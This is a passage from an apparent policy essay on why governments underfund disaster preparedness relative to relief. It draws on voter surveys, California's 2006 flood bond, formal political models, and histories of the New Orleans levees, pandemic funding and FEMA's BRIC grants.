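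Selection is a more serious problem, because legislators decide what goes on the ballot and when, and they have little reason to propose something they expect to lose. Comparing preparedness measures with other referendums helps, since legislators presumably choose those with the same care, but it can't show how voters would treat the many projects legislators never propose. If legislators mostly propose preparedness measures when a recent disaster has made them popular, the approval rate will overstate support in other years.

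Most of the successful measures also relied on bonds or existing reserves, so voters did not have to approve a new tax. The twelfth measure, California's Proposition 30 in 2022, was a citizens' initiative that would have raised taxes on incomes above $2 million. It failed, with 43% voting in favor. The result does not isolate willingness to pay for preparedness, because the tax would have funded both zero-emission vehicles and wildfire prevention.

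### California's Proposition 1E

The largest successful measure was California's Proposition 1E, the Disaster Preparedness and Flood Prevention Bond Act. It went to voters in November 2006, a little over a year after Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans. According to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 1E (2006)*, $3 billion of the $4.09 billion in bonds was for California's own aging levees in the Central Valley and the delta east of San Francisco. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2006), which advises the state legislature, estimated that repaying the bonds would cost about $8 billion over about 30 years at 5% interest.

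About two weeks before the election, a poll of 1,076 likely voters found 59.6% in favor of the measure, excluding the 11% who were undecided. It received 64.3% of the vote. Gilens and colleagues take this as a sign that people mean what they say about preparedness in surveys. The result is reassuring, but it is a single case and a fairly easy test. Asking people about a particular measure they are about to vote on is much less demanding than asking whether their general support for preparedness would affect their choice of governor.

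The timing of the vote, soon after Katrina, probably helped the flood bonds pass. In a survey of 2,000 voters by PPIC (2006), a California research institute, supporters mainly cited the importance of flood control and disaster preparedness, the state's future, and the poor condition of the levees. But a recent disaster does not guarantee that voters will approve bonds. Californians rejected the 1994 bonds after the Northridge earthquake struck their state that same year.

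The political setting in 2006 was also unusually favorable. About 53% of voters thought the state was heading in the right direction, up from 23% a year earlier. The Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a mostly Democratic legislature had agreed on a $37.3 billion package that included Proposition 1E. Voters approved all four of its bonds, with 57% to 64% in favor, so much of the support for flood control may have been support for public works in general. Proposition 1E still did better than the bonds for roads, schools and housing, and won 74% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

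People voted for the measure despite distrusting the government. Only 28% of voters trusted the state government to do what is right at least most of the time, and 57% thought it wasted a lot of tax money.

The same survey shows that broad support may count for little in an ordinary election. Only 14% of voters named any of the four bonds as the measure that interested them most. Fewer than 7% called water and flood control the state's most important issue. Baldassare (2006) reported in *PPIC Statewide Survey* that likely voters most wanted the candidates for governor to discuss immigration and education. In a referendum, people decide about levees alone, so someone could vote for the flood bonds and, on the same ballot, choose a candidate for governor entirely because of immigration.

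### Why surveys and election returns differ

Gilens and colleagues think the main difference is visibility. Their survey told everyone whether the governor had increased spending on preparedness or relief. In real life, relief arrives after an event that has been on the news for days, while a strengthened bridge may get one story in a local newspaper, and voters who never hear about the spending can't reward it.

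Differences in how many voters hear about each policy could reconcile the two kinds of evidence. A policy's effect on the incumbent's vote share is roughly the share of voters who hear about it multiplied by the gain among those voters. Suppose preparedness gains an incumbent 3.3 percentage points among voters who know about it and relief gains 1 point, matching the ratio from the governor test. If 10% of voters hear about the preparedness and 60% hear about the relief, preparedness adds 0.33 points to the incumbent's vote share and relief adds 0.60. Relief wins almost twice as many votes, even though informed voters care more about preparedness. With these gains, relief wins more votes whenever more than 3.3 times as many voters hear about it.

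Some evidence suggests that voters judge preparedness when they can see it. Gilens and colleagues describe a study by Arceneaux and Stein of a large American city that had a severe flood shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had a view on whether government policies had left their neighborhood more or less prepared, and these views were linked to opposition to the mayor. Existing opposition may partly explain these views, since people who already disliked the mayor had a reason to blame the city for the flood.

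Visibility probably isn't the whole explanation. Clearing debris after a storm is highly visible, but it won no votes in Healy and Malhotra's data. Gilens and colleagues accept that demand may be stronger for relief, whose benefits are concentrated on disaster victims, than for preparedness, whose benefits are diffuse. If that is the main reason relief wins votes, publicizing preparedness would help less than their survey implies.

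Party loyalty may also limit how much information changes voters' views of preparedness. Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community* reports that in a July 2026 poll of registered voters, 63% of Republicans but only 11% of Democrats were confident in the federal government's disaster preparedness. The president was a Republican at the time. Many voters may interpret news about preparedness according to what they already think of the party in power.

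### What legislators believe

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson and colleagues surveyed state legislators and the public, and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the study, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

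Legislators therefore underestimate support for preparedness and also give less weight to the support they do see. These errors could sustain themselves, because a legislator who thinks voters don't care about a flood wall has little reason to publicize it. Voters then don't hear about it and don't reward the legislator at the next election, which seems to confirm that they don't care.

But legislators seeking re-election may not be mistaken to give these opinions less weight, because they can misjudge what voters want and still be right about what will change their votes. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Short, one of Gilens's coauthors, says officials are wrong to assume that voters will not reward preparedness spending or may punish it. The evidence that voters won't punish it is fairly good, since neither the surveys nor the election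 returns show much backlash. The evidence that they will reward it comes mostly from how survey respondents judged hypothetical governors.

News coverage may change what officials do even if it changes few votes. Gilens and colleagues cite an experiment by Mullin and Hansen, who told randomly chosen local officials about newspaper coverage of an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. These officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase. They may have expected voters to hold them responsible once the problem was public.

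### Separating ignorance from indifference

Telling voters about preparedness spending should change how they vote if they are merely unaware of it, but should make no difference if they approve of it and don't care enough for it to affect their choice. None of these studies tests this in a real election.

A field experiment could test how learning about preparedness or relief spending affects votes. Researchers would pick places where an incumbent had recently paid for both, and randomly assign voting precincts to three groups. Before the election, households in one group would get a letter about a preparedness project, what it cost and what the incumbent did to fund it. Another group would get a similar letter about the relief, and the third a letter about something unrelated. The researchers would then compare official results across the three groups instead of relying on what people say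 they would do.

They would also need to interview some residents of each precinct to check that people had read and believed the letters. Otherwise, finding no effect on votes could mean that residents threw the letters away. If residents knew about the project and approved of it but voted as they would have anyway, that would be good evidence of indifference. The interviews should also record who had received relief money, to find out whether relief wins votes from people who only hear about it.

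The experiment would have to be large, because a small one could easily miss an effect that would decide a close race. Suppose the change in an incumbent's vote share since the last election typically varies by 4 percentage points between precincts. Detecting a 1-point effect with 80% power would then take about 250 precincts in each group.

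## Why officials may underprepare even when voters are rational

Officials can have good reasons to neglect preparedness even if voters want it and draw sensible conclusions from what they see. Researchers study these reasons with formal models, in which they specify who makes each decision and what each person knows and wants, then deduce what each person will do.

A model can prove that a cause would be enough to produce underpreparation without showing that the cause operates in any real government. A small preparedness budget is weak evidence for any one model, because several quite different models predict it. Comparing what each model predicts would make the budget grow is a better way to distinguish them.

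### Work that voters can't see

In *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, Fox and Van Weelden (2015) model an official who wants to keep his job and a voter who decides whether he does. The official can work on preventing a possible crisis or on things that benefit the voter if no crisis comes. The voter can't see what the official did or how able he is, so she judges his ability from the outcome. If a catastrophe is rare enough, the official neglects prevention even though it is in the voter's interest.

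A hypothetical mayor has time to either build flood defenses or repair roads, in a city with a 4% chance of a great flood each term. If the flood comes, the mayor is certain to win re-election with the defenses and certain to lose without them, so building them adds 4 percentage points (4% of 100) to the chance of re-election. Good roads add 10 points in any term without a flood, so repairing them adds 9.6 points (96% of 10), and the mayor chooses the roads.

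Suppose the defenses would prevent $10 billion of damage if there is a flood during the mayor's term, and the roads would be worth $100 million to residents if there is no flood. If the chance of a flood is 4%, the expected benefits are $400 million for the defenses and $96 million for the roads. A mayor who builds the roads therefore chooses the project worth less than a quarter as much.

Raising the damage to $100 billion would not change the mayor's choice, because the mayor can lose only one election over the flood. The legal scholar Richard Posner made this point informally in a passage quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), arguing that politicians with limited terms steeply discount unlikely disasters because the possible harm to their careers is "truncated". With these numbers, however, the mayor would build the defenses if the chance of a flood exceeded about 9%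 per term.

*The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) uses historical records to put the chance of a Category 5 hurricane near New Orleans at 2.4% in four years and 4.7% in eight. Experts had warned for years that the levees could not withstand a strong hurricane. The paper describes the failure to improve them as a rational bet for the government but a poor one for residents. The four-year chance of a storm strong enough to overwhelm the levees was probably higher than 2.4%, since Katrina had weakened to Category 3 when it reached Louisiana and storms of that strength are more common. People also remember the New Orleans example because the bet failed.

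The neglect depends on voters being unable to see the official's work. If residents could see the flood defenses and gave the mayor 6 extra points for them in every term without a flood, the defenses would be worth about 9.8 points, slightly more than the roads.

### Warnings that a quiet term discredits

Officials often know more about a risk than voters do, and they may have reason to conceal a high risk. In Benoît and Dubra's model, an official receives private information that the chance of a disaster is either high or low. This information is correct if the official is competent and uninformative if he is not. The official announces a risk level and spends accordingly. Voters then see whether a disaster happens, and re-elect the official if he now seems more likely to be competent than a challenger.

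Suppose the risk is either 10% or 1% per term, with equal probability, and half of all politicians are competent. If voters assume announcements are honest, they can use Bayes' rule at the end of the term to calculate the probability that the official is competent.

| Official's announcement | No disaster | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 48.8% | 64.5% |
| Low risk | 51.2% | 15.4% |

Suppose an official is confident that the risk of a disaster is 10%. If he warns voters honestly and no disaster occurs, they will think he is 48.8% likely to be competent, slightly less than the 50% they expect of a challenger, and he will lose. If he announces a low risk and no disaster occurs, he will win. His chance of re-election is 10% if he is honest and 90% if he conceals the risk.

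Voters who understand this will stop believing the announcements. Benoît and Dubra prove that when there is at most one disaster per term, and its probability is always below 50%, officials' announcements cannot convey any information in equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behavior). With fully rational voters, the model therefore predicts that officials' information about the risk is wasted. To get underinvestment, Benoît and Dubra assume that voters naively treat spending as an honest sign of the risk. Under that assumption, officials who know the risk is high spend as if it were low.

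The result also depends on very small differences in reputation. In the example, the official loses office because voters' confidence in him falls from 50% to 48.8%. Real elections depend on many issues, so a change that small should have only a small effect. If the chance of re-election rose in proportion to reputation, an official who knew the risk was 10% would do better to say so. His average reputation would be 50.4% with an honest warning and 47.6% without one, because a disaster after a reassuring announcement would damage his reputation so much. Benoît and Dubra accept that an official's other decisions can offset the effect.

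Longer terms can help because they allow more time for events to confirm a warning. Guaranteed re-election would also remove officials' reason to hide a risk, but they would then have no reason to spend anything on assessing it.

Years without a disaster can reduce preparedness even when nobody is thinking about elections. Suppose an engineer estimates a 1% yearly risk from evidence equivalent to 10 disasters in 1,000 years. After 50 more years without a disaster, the engineer's estimate falls to 10 in 1,050, or 0.95%. An official who heard only "1%", and treats it as 1 disaster in 100 years, lowers the estimate to 1 in 150, or 0.67%. Both have updated correctly on the evidence they think they have, but the official will now spend less than the engineer would advise.

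Benoît and Dubra use this part of their analysis to explain industrial accidents. The space shuttle Challenger exploded after 24 successful shuttle launches, and the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident found that after years of safe operation, the belief that nuclear plants were safe had become a conviction. New technologies should be especially prone to this problem, because early estimates of their risks rest on little experience.

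### Spending that looks self-serving

Voters may also doubt an official's motives for spending money. In *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), politicians know their own motives but voters do not. Prevention has an immediate cost, and its benefits come over time. Gailmard and Patty show that fully rational voters can re-elect incumbents at very high rates even when they are certain that those incumbents spend too little on prevention. The same voters would punish an incumbent who spent more.

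A hypothetical example, not taken from Gailmard and Patty, shows how suspicion can have this effect. Suppose 60% of mayors are honest and 40% would use a flood budget to enrich friends who own construction firms. Voters see the size of the budget but can't tell how much of it goes into the flood wall. All the honest mayors keep their budgets small. Most of the dishonest ones do too, because they want to stay in office. But a quarter of the dishonest mayors, or 10% of all mayors, pass large budgets to enrich their friends and accept defeat.

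Every large budget now comes from a dishonest mayor, so voters are right to remove anyone who proposes one. Among the 90% of mayors with small budgets, two-thirds are honest, while a challenger has only a 60% chance of being honest, so voters re-elect every mayor with a small budget. Even if everyone knows that the town needs a flood wall, an honest mayor who proposed it would appear dishonest. Voters can't solve this by promising to reward large budgets, because dishonest mayors would propose them too. The pattern lasts as long as honest mayors would rather keep their jobs than propose the wall and lose them.

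If this is how voters think, evidence of punishment will be hard to find, because few officials will risk being punished. American county election returns show neither a clear penalty nor a reward for preparedness spending. Gilens and colleagues found that survey respondents favored hypothetical governors who had increased it, which counts against a general tendency to punish such spending. But respondents were told that the money had gone to preparedness, which removed most of the doubt that the invented case depends on.

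Waiting for a disaster can also be reasonable when funders suspect that money for prevention will be misused. *Useless Prevention vs. Costly Remediation* (Forand 2015) models a principal, such as a legislature, that sets a budget for an agent who privately knows how serious a problem is. The agent can spend the money on the problem or divert it. A serious problem keeps producing disasters at random until someone spends enough to fix it. The principal can fund prevention and waste money on agents whose problems are trivial, or wait and fund repairs after a disaster shows that the problem is serious.

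Suppose ten towns each ask the legislature for $10 million to strengthen a levee. Only two of the levees are weak, and only the towns know which. Paying every town would cost $100 million. If the legislature waits, the two weak levees will eventually fail, each causing $30 million in damage and needing $10 million in repairs, for a total of $80 million. Waiting is cheaper than paying every town, although strengthening just the two weak levees at the start would have cost $20 million.

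In this example the legislature is spending as well as it can with what it knows, so it is not being shortsighted. It needs a reliable inspection. If inspectors could identify the weak levees for less than $6 million per town, inspecting all ten and repairing two would be better than waiting.

### Blame for precautions that prove unnecessary

An official who acts against a threat can suffer if the threat never appears. SWP, a German research institute for international affairs, describes health warnings that proved inaccurate. A Council of Europe parliamentary investigation later accused the health authorities of causing unjustified panic and wasting public money.

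*To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models this danger. An incumbent decides whether to pay for a measure that would certainly prevent a possible disaster. A competent incumbent knows the actual risk, and an incompetent one knows only the average risk. Voters can't tell which kind they have, but they see whether the incumbent acted and whether a disaster happened. After a precaution, they may or may not learn whether it was needed. For example, if a floodgate holds back all the water, voters may not know how bad the flood would have been, but if a little gets past, they can see that the floodgate was needed.

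Fishman and Klunover first consider backward-looking voters, who ask only whether the decision looks right on election day. Let r be the incumbent's estimate of the risk, and y the probability that nobody will learn whether a precaution was needed. An incumbent who does nothing keeps the job if no disaster comes, which has probability 1 − r. An incumbent who acts keeps the job if the need stays unknown or if evidence confirms it, which has probability y + (1 − y)r. Acting is therefore the safer choice when

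r > (1 − y) / (2 − y)

| Chance that nobody learns whether the precaution was needed | Risk above which the incumbent acts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

If prevention costs a tenth as much as the disaster, voters should want it whenever the risk exceeds 10%. But if voters always find out whether a threat was real, incumbents ignore every threat with a risk below 50%, because voters punish precautions that proved unnecessary, even those that were wise at the time. If voters never find out, incumbents act on even trivial threats. Incumbents come closest to what voters want when voters find out in about 10% of cases.

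Fishman and Klunover find that policy is worse when voters are forward-looking and also consider what a decision implies about an incumbent's competence. Suppose incompetent incumbents, who know only the average risk, always act. Competent ones would sometimes see that the risk was low and do nothing. Acting would then suggest incompetence, so voters would remove anyone who acted, and every incumbent would stop. If incompetent incumbents instead never acted, doing nothing would suggest incompetence, and every incumbent would start to act. The only stable outcomes are that every incumbent always acts or that none ever does, and in both cases competent incumbents ignore what they know about the risk.

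Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, prevention costs $100 million, and the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. If voters are backward-looking and there is a 90% chance that the need for prevention stays hidden, a competent incumbent acts only when the risk is 18%. Half the time the incumbent spends $100 million on prevention, and half the time there is a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $20 million, so the average cost is $60 million. If voters are forward-looking, the average cost is $100 million whether incumbents always act or never do, so voters lose an average of $40 million by being forward-looking.

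Fishman and Klunover's model better explains why officials might ignore good information than why they would spend too little, since officials take every precaution in one of its two patterns. It also reverses the lesson of Ashworth and colleagues' hurricane example, in which voters gained by learning about incumbents' ability from a storm's effects. In Fishman and Klunover's model, voters judge ability from the decision itself, and competent incumbents protect themselves by making the same decisions as incompetent ones.

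### Why a promise to withhold relief is not believed

Relief can reduce preparedness even if officials care only about the public's welfare. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott 1977) illustrates the problem with a floodplain where it would be best for nobody to live. People build there anyway because they know that once they do, the government's best response will be to protect them with dams and levees.

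Suppose a group of families would gain $50 million by living on a floodplain instead of elsewhere. Floods would cause them $120 million in damage, which the government could prevent by building an $80 million levee. If the families expected no help, they would stay away. But once their houses are there, the government builds the levee because it costs less than the damage it prevents. The families gain $50 million, but the levee costs $80 million, so society as a whole loses $30 million.

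Kydland and Prescott stress that the government weighs all the future effects of its decision, so shortsightedness is not the problem. But by the time it decides, the houses exist, and refusing to protect them can't undo that. It would have done better to limit its choices earlier, for example by banning construction. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives another possible rule, "no flood relief, period". That rule would be much less credible than a building ban, because lawmakers would have to enforce it while constituents were homeless, and they could repeal it.

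In Kydland and Prescott's example, the families' bad decision leads to more levees, which are a form of preparedness. Expected help can explain too little preparedness only if it comes as relief. Economists often analyze that case as a "Samaritan's dilemma", a term from a 1975 essay by James Buchanan. According to ProMarket, an online economics publication, economists use the term when a benevolent person or institution gives money to people in need who then don't use it to improve their situation.

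The Samaritan's dilemma can arise even when the helper is not especially kind. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* points out that Buchanan assumed nothing about the Samaritan's motives, and argues that altruism alone does not produce the dilemma. A politician who sends relief to win votes could therefore face the same dilemma as one who sends it out of compassion. If relief wins votes, as election returns suggest, a politician's threat to withhold it is even less believable.

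Consider a town that could spend $10 million on a flood wall and avoid an expected $20 million of damage. If it expects the national government to cover 75% of any damage, the wall saves the town itself only $5 million, and it does not build. More generally, if relief covers a share s of the loss, a town that looks only at its own budget will build when

benefit-cost ratio > 1 / (1 − s)

A town that expects no disaster relief builds any project with a benefit-cost ratio above 1. If relief will cover 50% of its losses, the ratio must exceed 2, and at 75% it must exceed 4. The same moral hazard affects a household deciding whether to elevate its house. It should be weaker for measures that mainly save lives, such as tornado shelters, because relief can't compensate people who have died.

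The national government can restore the incentive by paying for preparedness as well as relief. If it also covered 75% of the wall's cost, the town would pay $2.5 million to save itself $5 million, and would build the wall. *Towards an Understanding of the Root Causes of Forced Migration* (Cohen and Werker, 2004) similarly recommends that international donors who offer free relief offer free prevention too.

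Their model applies the idea to national governments that expect foreign aid. A government divides its money between disaster prevention and other uses, and cares about public welfare, its own political strength and its income. After a disaster, aid agencies help the victims until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. If a government plans to protect people less than the agencies eventually would, its prevention spending doesn't change how well off the victims end up, because aid fills the gap. The government is therefore tempted to neglect prevention altogether. Officials who can steal some of the aid, or whose opponents live in the threatened region, have even more reason to do so.

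This "bailout effect" depends on agencies being unable to discourage neglect beforehand. Cohen and Werker suggest that donors could automatically withdraw some ordinary aid from a government after a disaster with many deaths. But few would believe this threat either, since it means withdrawing money from a country full of victims. Their alternative, a bonus for governments that keep disaster deaths low, would be easier to carry out but would also reward hiding deaths.

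### How large the moral hazard is

Cohen and Werker expect governments that can't count on foreign aid to prepare better, and they support their model with cases from Libya and South Africa. Under Muammar Qaddafi, Libya recorded one natural disaster after 1969, while neighboring Algeria had 43 and Tunisia 11. In South Africa, disasters killed 808 people from 1962 to early 1990, when the country was an international outcast, and 920 from March 1990 to 2002. Yearly deaths were about two and a half times as high in the later period, even though disaster deaths in Africa as a whole fell sharply.

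These comparisons are only suggestive. Cohen and Werker did not run statistical tests because isolated governments may conceal disasters. Libya has a smaller population than Algeria and faces different hazards, and a few large events can determine a country's death toll. Sudan and North Korea were also outcasts but had devastating disasters, which Cohen and Werker attribute to other causes.

The American evidence concerns farmers on land that often floods. A Minnesota couple collected crop insurance after almost every annual flood and joked that they needed to harvest only one crop in three to break even. In 1994 the Department of Agriculture proposed wider insurance coverage, partly because many farmers went without insurance and relied on the disaster payments that Congress routinely approved. These cases show that people respond to expected help, but they don't measure how much preparedness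 the country loses as a result.

American damage records show little sign of a large moral hazard effect, since neither Healy and Malhotra nor Davlasheridze and colleagues linked relief to higher losses. But moral hazard comes from the relief people expect, and people in a county that has never received relief may still expect it after a flood. Comparing counties by the relief they received therefore can't show how all of them would act if nobody expected relief.

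Researchers could get a better estimate from a rule change that affected only some places. If a government raised the share of damage that some towns must cover themselves, researchers could check whether those towns then adopted stricter building codes or spent more on drainage than similar towns under the old rule. They would also need to check whether local officials believed the new rule would still apply after the next disaster.

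### Telling the explanations apart

The models imply different responses to publicity, rarity, trust and audits. The predictions below follow from the models' assumptions or from the examples above, but the researchers do not state all of them. "Rarer disasters" means disasters that happen less often but do enough extra damage each time to keep the expected loss the same.

| Reason for underpreparing | Publicity about the work | Rarer disasters | More trust in officials | Audits |
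|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters can't see the work | More preparedness | Less preparedness | Helps if voters credit unseen work | Help if they show the work |
| Voters suspect the motive | Helps only if it shows where the money goes | No clear effect | More preparedness | Help if they trace the money |
| Voters punish needless precautions | Hurts if it shows that a threat was not real | Less preparedness | Helps if voters forgive false alarms | Hurt if they judge by hindsight |
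| People expect relief | Little effect | Little effect | Hurts if people trust the promise of relief | Help if relief depends on passing them |

The survey by Gilens and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of publicity. Its result is consistent with the explanation that voters usually can't see preparedness work, but the governors in the survey were hypothetical.

The evidence on trust is mixed. People who distrust the government support preparedness less, as expected if voters suspect officials' motives, but Californians approved the 2006 flood bonds despite widespread distrust. However, a ballot measure specifies what the money is for, so officials have less room to divert it than they do with an ordinary budget.

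The American election returns can't show whether a hazard's rarity matters, because they combine hazards that strike every year with hazards that strike once a century. A direct test would compare spending on hazards with similar expected losses but very different frequencies, such as hailstorms and major earthquakes. If officials spend much less on the rare hazard even though protection against it is at least as cost-effective, that would favor the explanations based on re-election over moral hazard. Researchers would have to allow for the greater uncertainty about rare events, which could make even a selfless official hesitate.

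An audit's effect should depend on when it happens. If inspectors find a weak levee before a flood, the legislature has a reason to pay for repairs, and the official who asked for them has some protection from blame. If reviewers conclude years later that the flood never came and the money was wasted, the next official would be more cautious about spending. A government could test whether inspection results increase repair spending by inspecting levees in many towns and publishing the results before the budget vote in a randomly chosen group of towns and after it in the rest. It could then compare the spending approved for similar weak levees in the two groups.

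## What governments did before and after particular disasters

The histories of particular programs offer evidence on whether a disaster leads governments to fund preparedness, how long the funding lasts, and whether governments ever prepare without a disaster. In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a neglected problem on the political agenda. New Orleans had two such events, Hurricane Betsy in 1965 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

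### New Orleans from Betsy to Katrina

Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in September 1965, and Congress authorized a hurricane protection project for the area the same year. *Army Corps of Engineers* (Mittal 2005), GAO testimony to the Senate ten weeks after Katrina, gives the project's history. The Corps, which builds most large federal flood defenses, planned to build levees, floodwalls and barriers to protect the area from a storm about as strong as a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane. It expected to finish in about 13 years.

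The project's original cost estimate was in 1961 dollars, so planning had probably begun well before Hurricane Betsy. Congress seems to have agreed to pay for the engineers' existing plan because of the hurricane.

The completion date then slipped repeatedly. The figures for 1976 come from an earlier report by GAO, and the others from Mittal.

| Date of estimate | Expected completion | Estimated cost |
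|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1978 | $85 million |
| 1976 | 1991 | $352 million |
| 1981 | 2008 | $757 million, excluding work along the drainage canals |
| 2005 | 2015 | $738 million |

Inflation accounts for almost two-thirds of the cost increase up to 1976. Even at the higher cost, the project had a benefit-cost ratio of about 13 to 1, so the delay was expensive. At a 3% discount rate, postponing the entire project by 13 years would have reduced the present value of its net benefits by about a third, but the actual loss was probably smaller because the half-built levees gave some protection.

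Much of the delay after Hurricane Betsy came from engineering problems, local disputes and a court order, rather than from voters forgetting the storm or Congress cutting off money. The Corps ran into weak foundations, and local interests who disagreed with parts of the plan were slow to grant it rights-of-way. Environmental groups and residents opposed the barriers meant to keep storm surges out of Lake Pontchartrain, and in December 1977 a federal court stopped work on them until the Corps revised its environmental study. In 1982, when GAO reported that completion had slipped to 2008, the Corps's New Orleans office still considered the project a high priority. The Corps gave up on the barriers in the mid-1980s and switched to higher levees.

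Money later became a constraint. Annual federal appropriations fell from $15–20 million in the mid-1990s to $5–7 million in the three years before Katrina. Mittal notes that a decline may be normal as a project nears completion. But by then the Corps could not pay for new construction contracts, and several levees had sunk and needed raising. The Corps said it could have spent $20 million in fiscal 2006.

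In 2005, about $70 million of the federal share remained to be spent. That would take ten years at $7 million a year, which matches the expected completion date of 2015, but only three and a half years at $20 million a year. Tight budgets therefore probably explain much of the delay expected after 2005, although they don't explain why the project had missed its 1978 deadline.

Faster funding might not have saved New Orleans. The floodwalls that broke along the drainage canals were already complete when Hurricane Katrina arrived. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans* named poor design as one possible cause, and the Army Corps of Engineers acknowledged design failures in 2006. Some unfinished levees may have let in more water, but the best-known breaches are evidence of bad engineering rather than underfunding.

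The failure to study stronger protection is a clearer example of neglect. In 2002 the Corps completed a preliminary study of how to protect the Louisiana coast from larger hurricanes. The full study would have taken at least five years and cost about $8 million. In March 2005 the Corps set aside $79,000 to plan the full study and negotiate cost sharing, and the president's next budget included nothing for it. Even if the study had started on time, it could not have led to new defenses by August 2005, but $8 million was a small amount to spend to learn what they would cost.

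### Money and attention after Katrina

Hurricane Katrina led to far more preparedness spending than Hurricane Betsy had. According to Healy and Malhotra, Congress reorganized FEMA in 2006 and provided $3.6 billion for levees and other flood control. Katrina also helped win voter approval for California's Proposition 1E, which paid for levees about 2,000 miles from New Orleans.

Healy and Malhotra argue that even Hurricane Katrina raised public interest in preparedness only temporarily, citing polls from New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top rebuilding concern.

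The fall looks larger than it was because the earlier poll counted two answers per person. If half of the 30% would have put the levees first, the comparable fall is from 15% to 2%. That is still steep, but it doesn't necessarily mean residents had forgotten the flood. They may have changed their answers because the Corps had repaired the broken floodwalls by then, while crime and housing remained serious problems.

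After Hurricane Katrina, Congress eventually provided about $14.5 billion for a stronger flood protection system around New Orleans. Work continued after public attention faded, and the Army Corps of Engineers had most of the system in place by 2011. Large sums approved soon after a disaster can pay for years of construction without voters' continued interest. The greater danger may come later, when the levees sink and someone has to find money every year to raise them. If the levees work, people won't have a recent flood to remind them why the maintenance is needed.

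Hurricane Andrew in 1992 led President Clinton to reorganize FEMA, but Healy and Malhotra report that preparedness efforts lapsed when no major storm followed.

These examples are memorable partly because the disasters were so large, and most disasters release much less money. The American and Italian spending records are a better guide than Katrina to what usually happens, because they include the many floods that are little remembered outside the areas they hit. In those records, preparedness spending did not generally follow damage.

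### Airport security after 2001

Within about ten weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a federal agency to screen airline passengers, and the agency still operates. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the government may have spent too much on airline security for the same reason that it spends too little on flood control. Voters can reward spending that they see, and passengers see the screening every time they fly.

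Airport screening is a useful comparison because, like a levee, it protects everyone who depends on it and pays nobody directly. If voters cared only about personal payments, politicians would have had little electoral reason to expand it. Visibility could plausibly explain the difference, but so could fear of terrorism, which people may experience differently from fear of a flood. Passengers also help pay for screening through a ticket fee, a source of income that most flood defenses lack.

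Healy and Malhotra don't estimate the benefits, so their suggestion of overspending is a guess. A security measure that costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of harm would be worth the money if the chance of such an attack would otherwise be above 2% a year. Analysts disagree about that probability much more than about the chance of a flood. There hasn't been another attack on the scale of 2001, but that could be because the measures worked or because the risk was always small.

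### Pandemic funding

Pandemic preparedness has received several bursts of funding. After a deadly bird flu spread in Asia, Congress approved about $6 billion in 2005 and 2006 for vaccines, antiviral drugs and planning. Congress acted on a warning from abroad, before any disaster at home, and the virus never caused a pandemic.

The main U.S. federal grants that help states and cities prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in fiscal 2002, just after the anthrax attacks, to about $675 million in fiscal 2020, before adjusting for inflation. The federal government handed out many of the N95 masks in the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when Covid-19 arrived.

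Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for relief and response. But it did not fund either of two White House proposals to prepare for future pandemics, one in 2021 for about $65 billion and one in 2022 for $88 billion over five years. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines. It argued that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim that many vaccine researchers disputed.

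A rough calculation shows why the refusal could be costly. Suppose a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm has a 2% chance of starting each year, for an expected loss of $200 billion a year. If spare vaccine factories shortened the pandemic enough to avoid 5% of the harm, they would save an average of $10 billion a year. They would be worth keeping ready for any annual cost below that, even though they would stand idle in most years.

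The severity of a disaster is evidently a poor predictor of how much governments then spend on preparedness. One possible reason is that Covid-19 divided the parties over vaccines and public health powers, whereas few people in New Orleans opposed repairing the levees. Congress had also just spent trillions of dollars on the Covid-19 response, which may have made it reluctant to pass another large health bill.

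### FEMA's canceled grants

BRIC, FEMA's main pre-disaster grant program, had support from both parties when it began. President Trump signed the law authorizing it in 2018. Before BRIC, most federal mitigation money arrived after a disaster. GAO's *Disaster Resilience* (2021) found that about 88% of the more than $11 billion FEMA obligated for mitigation from fiscal 2010 to 2018 went through post-disaster programs.

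According to the Congressional Research Service, the Covid-19 disaster declarations added a large sum to BRIC's set-aside from disaster aid just as the program was starting. This money therefore helped pay for flood walls without a separate vote in Congress.

FEMA was much better at choosing projects than at paying for them. The figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026).

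| Fiscal year | Available | Requested | Selected for funding | Obligated by March 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $500 million | $3.1 billion | $487 million | $251 million |
| 2021 | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | $987 million | $364 million |
| 2022 | $2.3 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $359 million |
| 2023 | $1 billion | $5.4 billion | $991 million | $39 million |
| Total | $4.8 billion | $15.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $1.0 billion |

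Even for fiscal 2020, FEMA had obligated only about half of the money. It had obligated at least some for 353 of that year's 380 selected applications, so the large or phased projects were probably the slowest.

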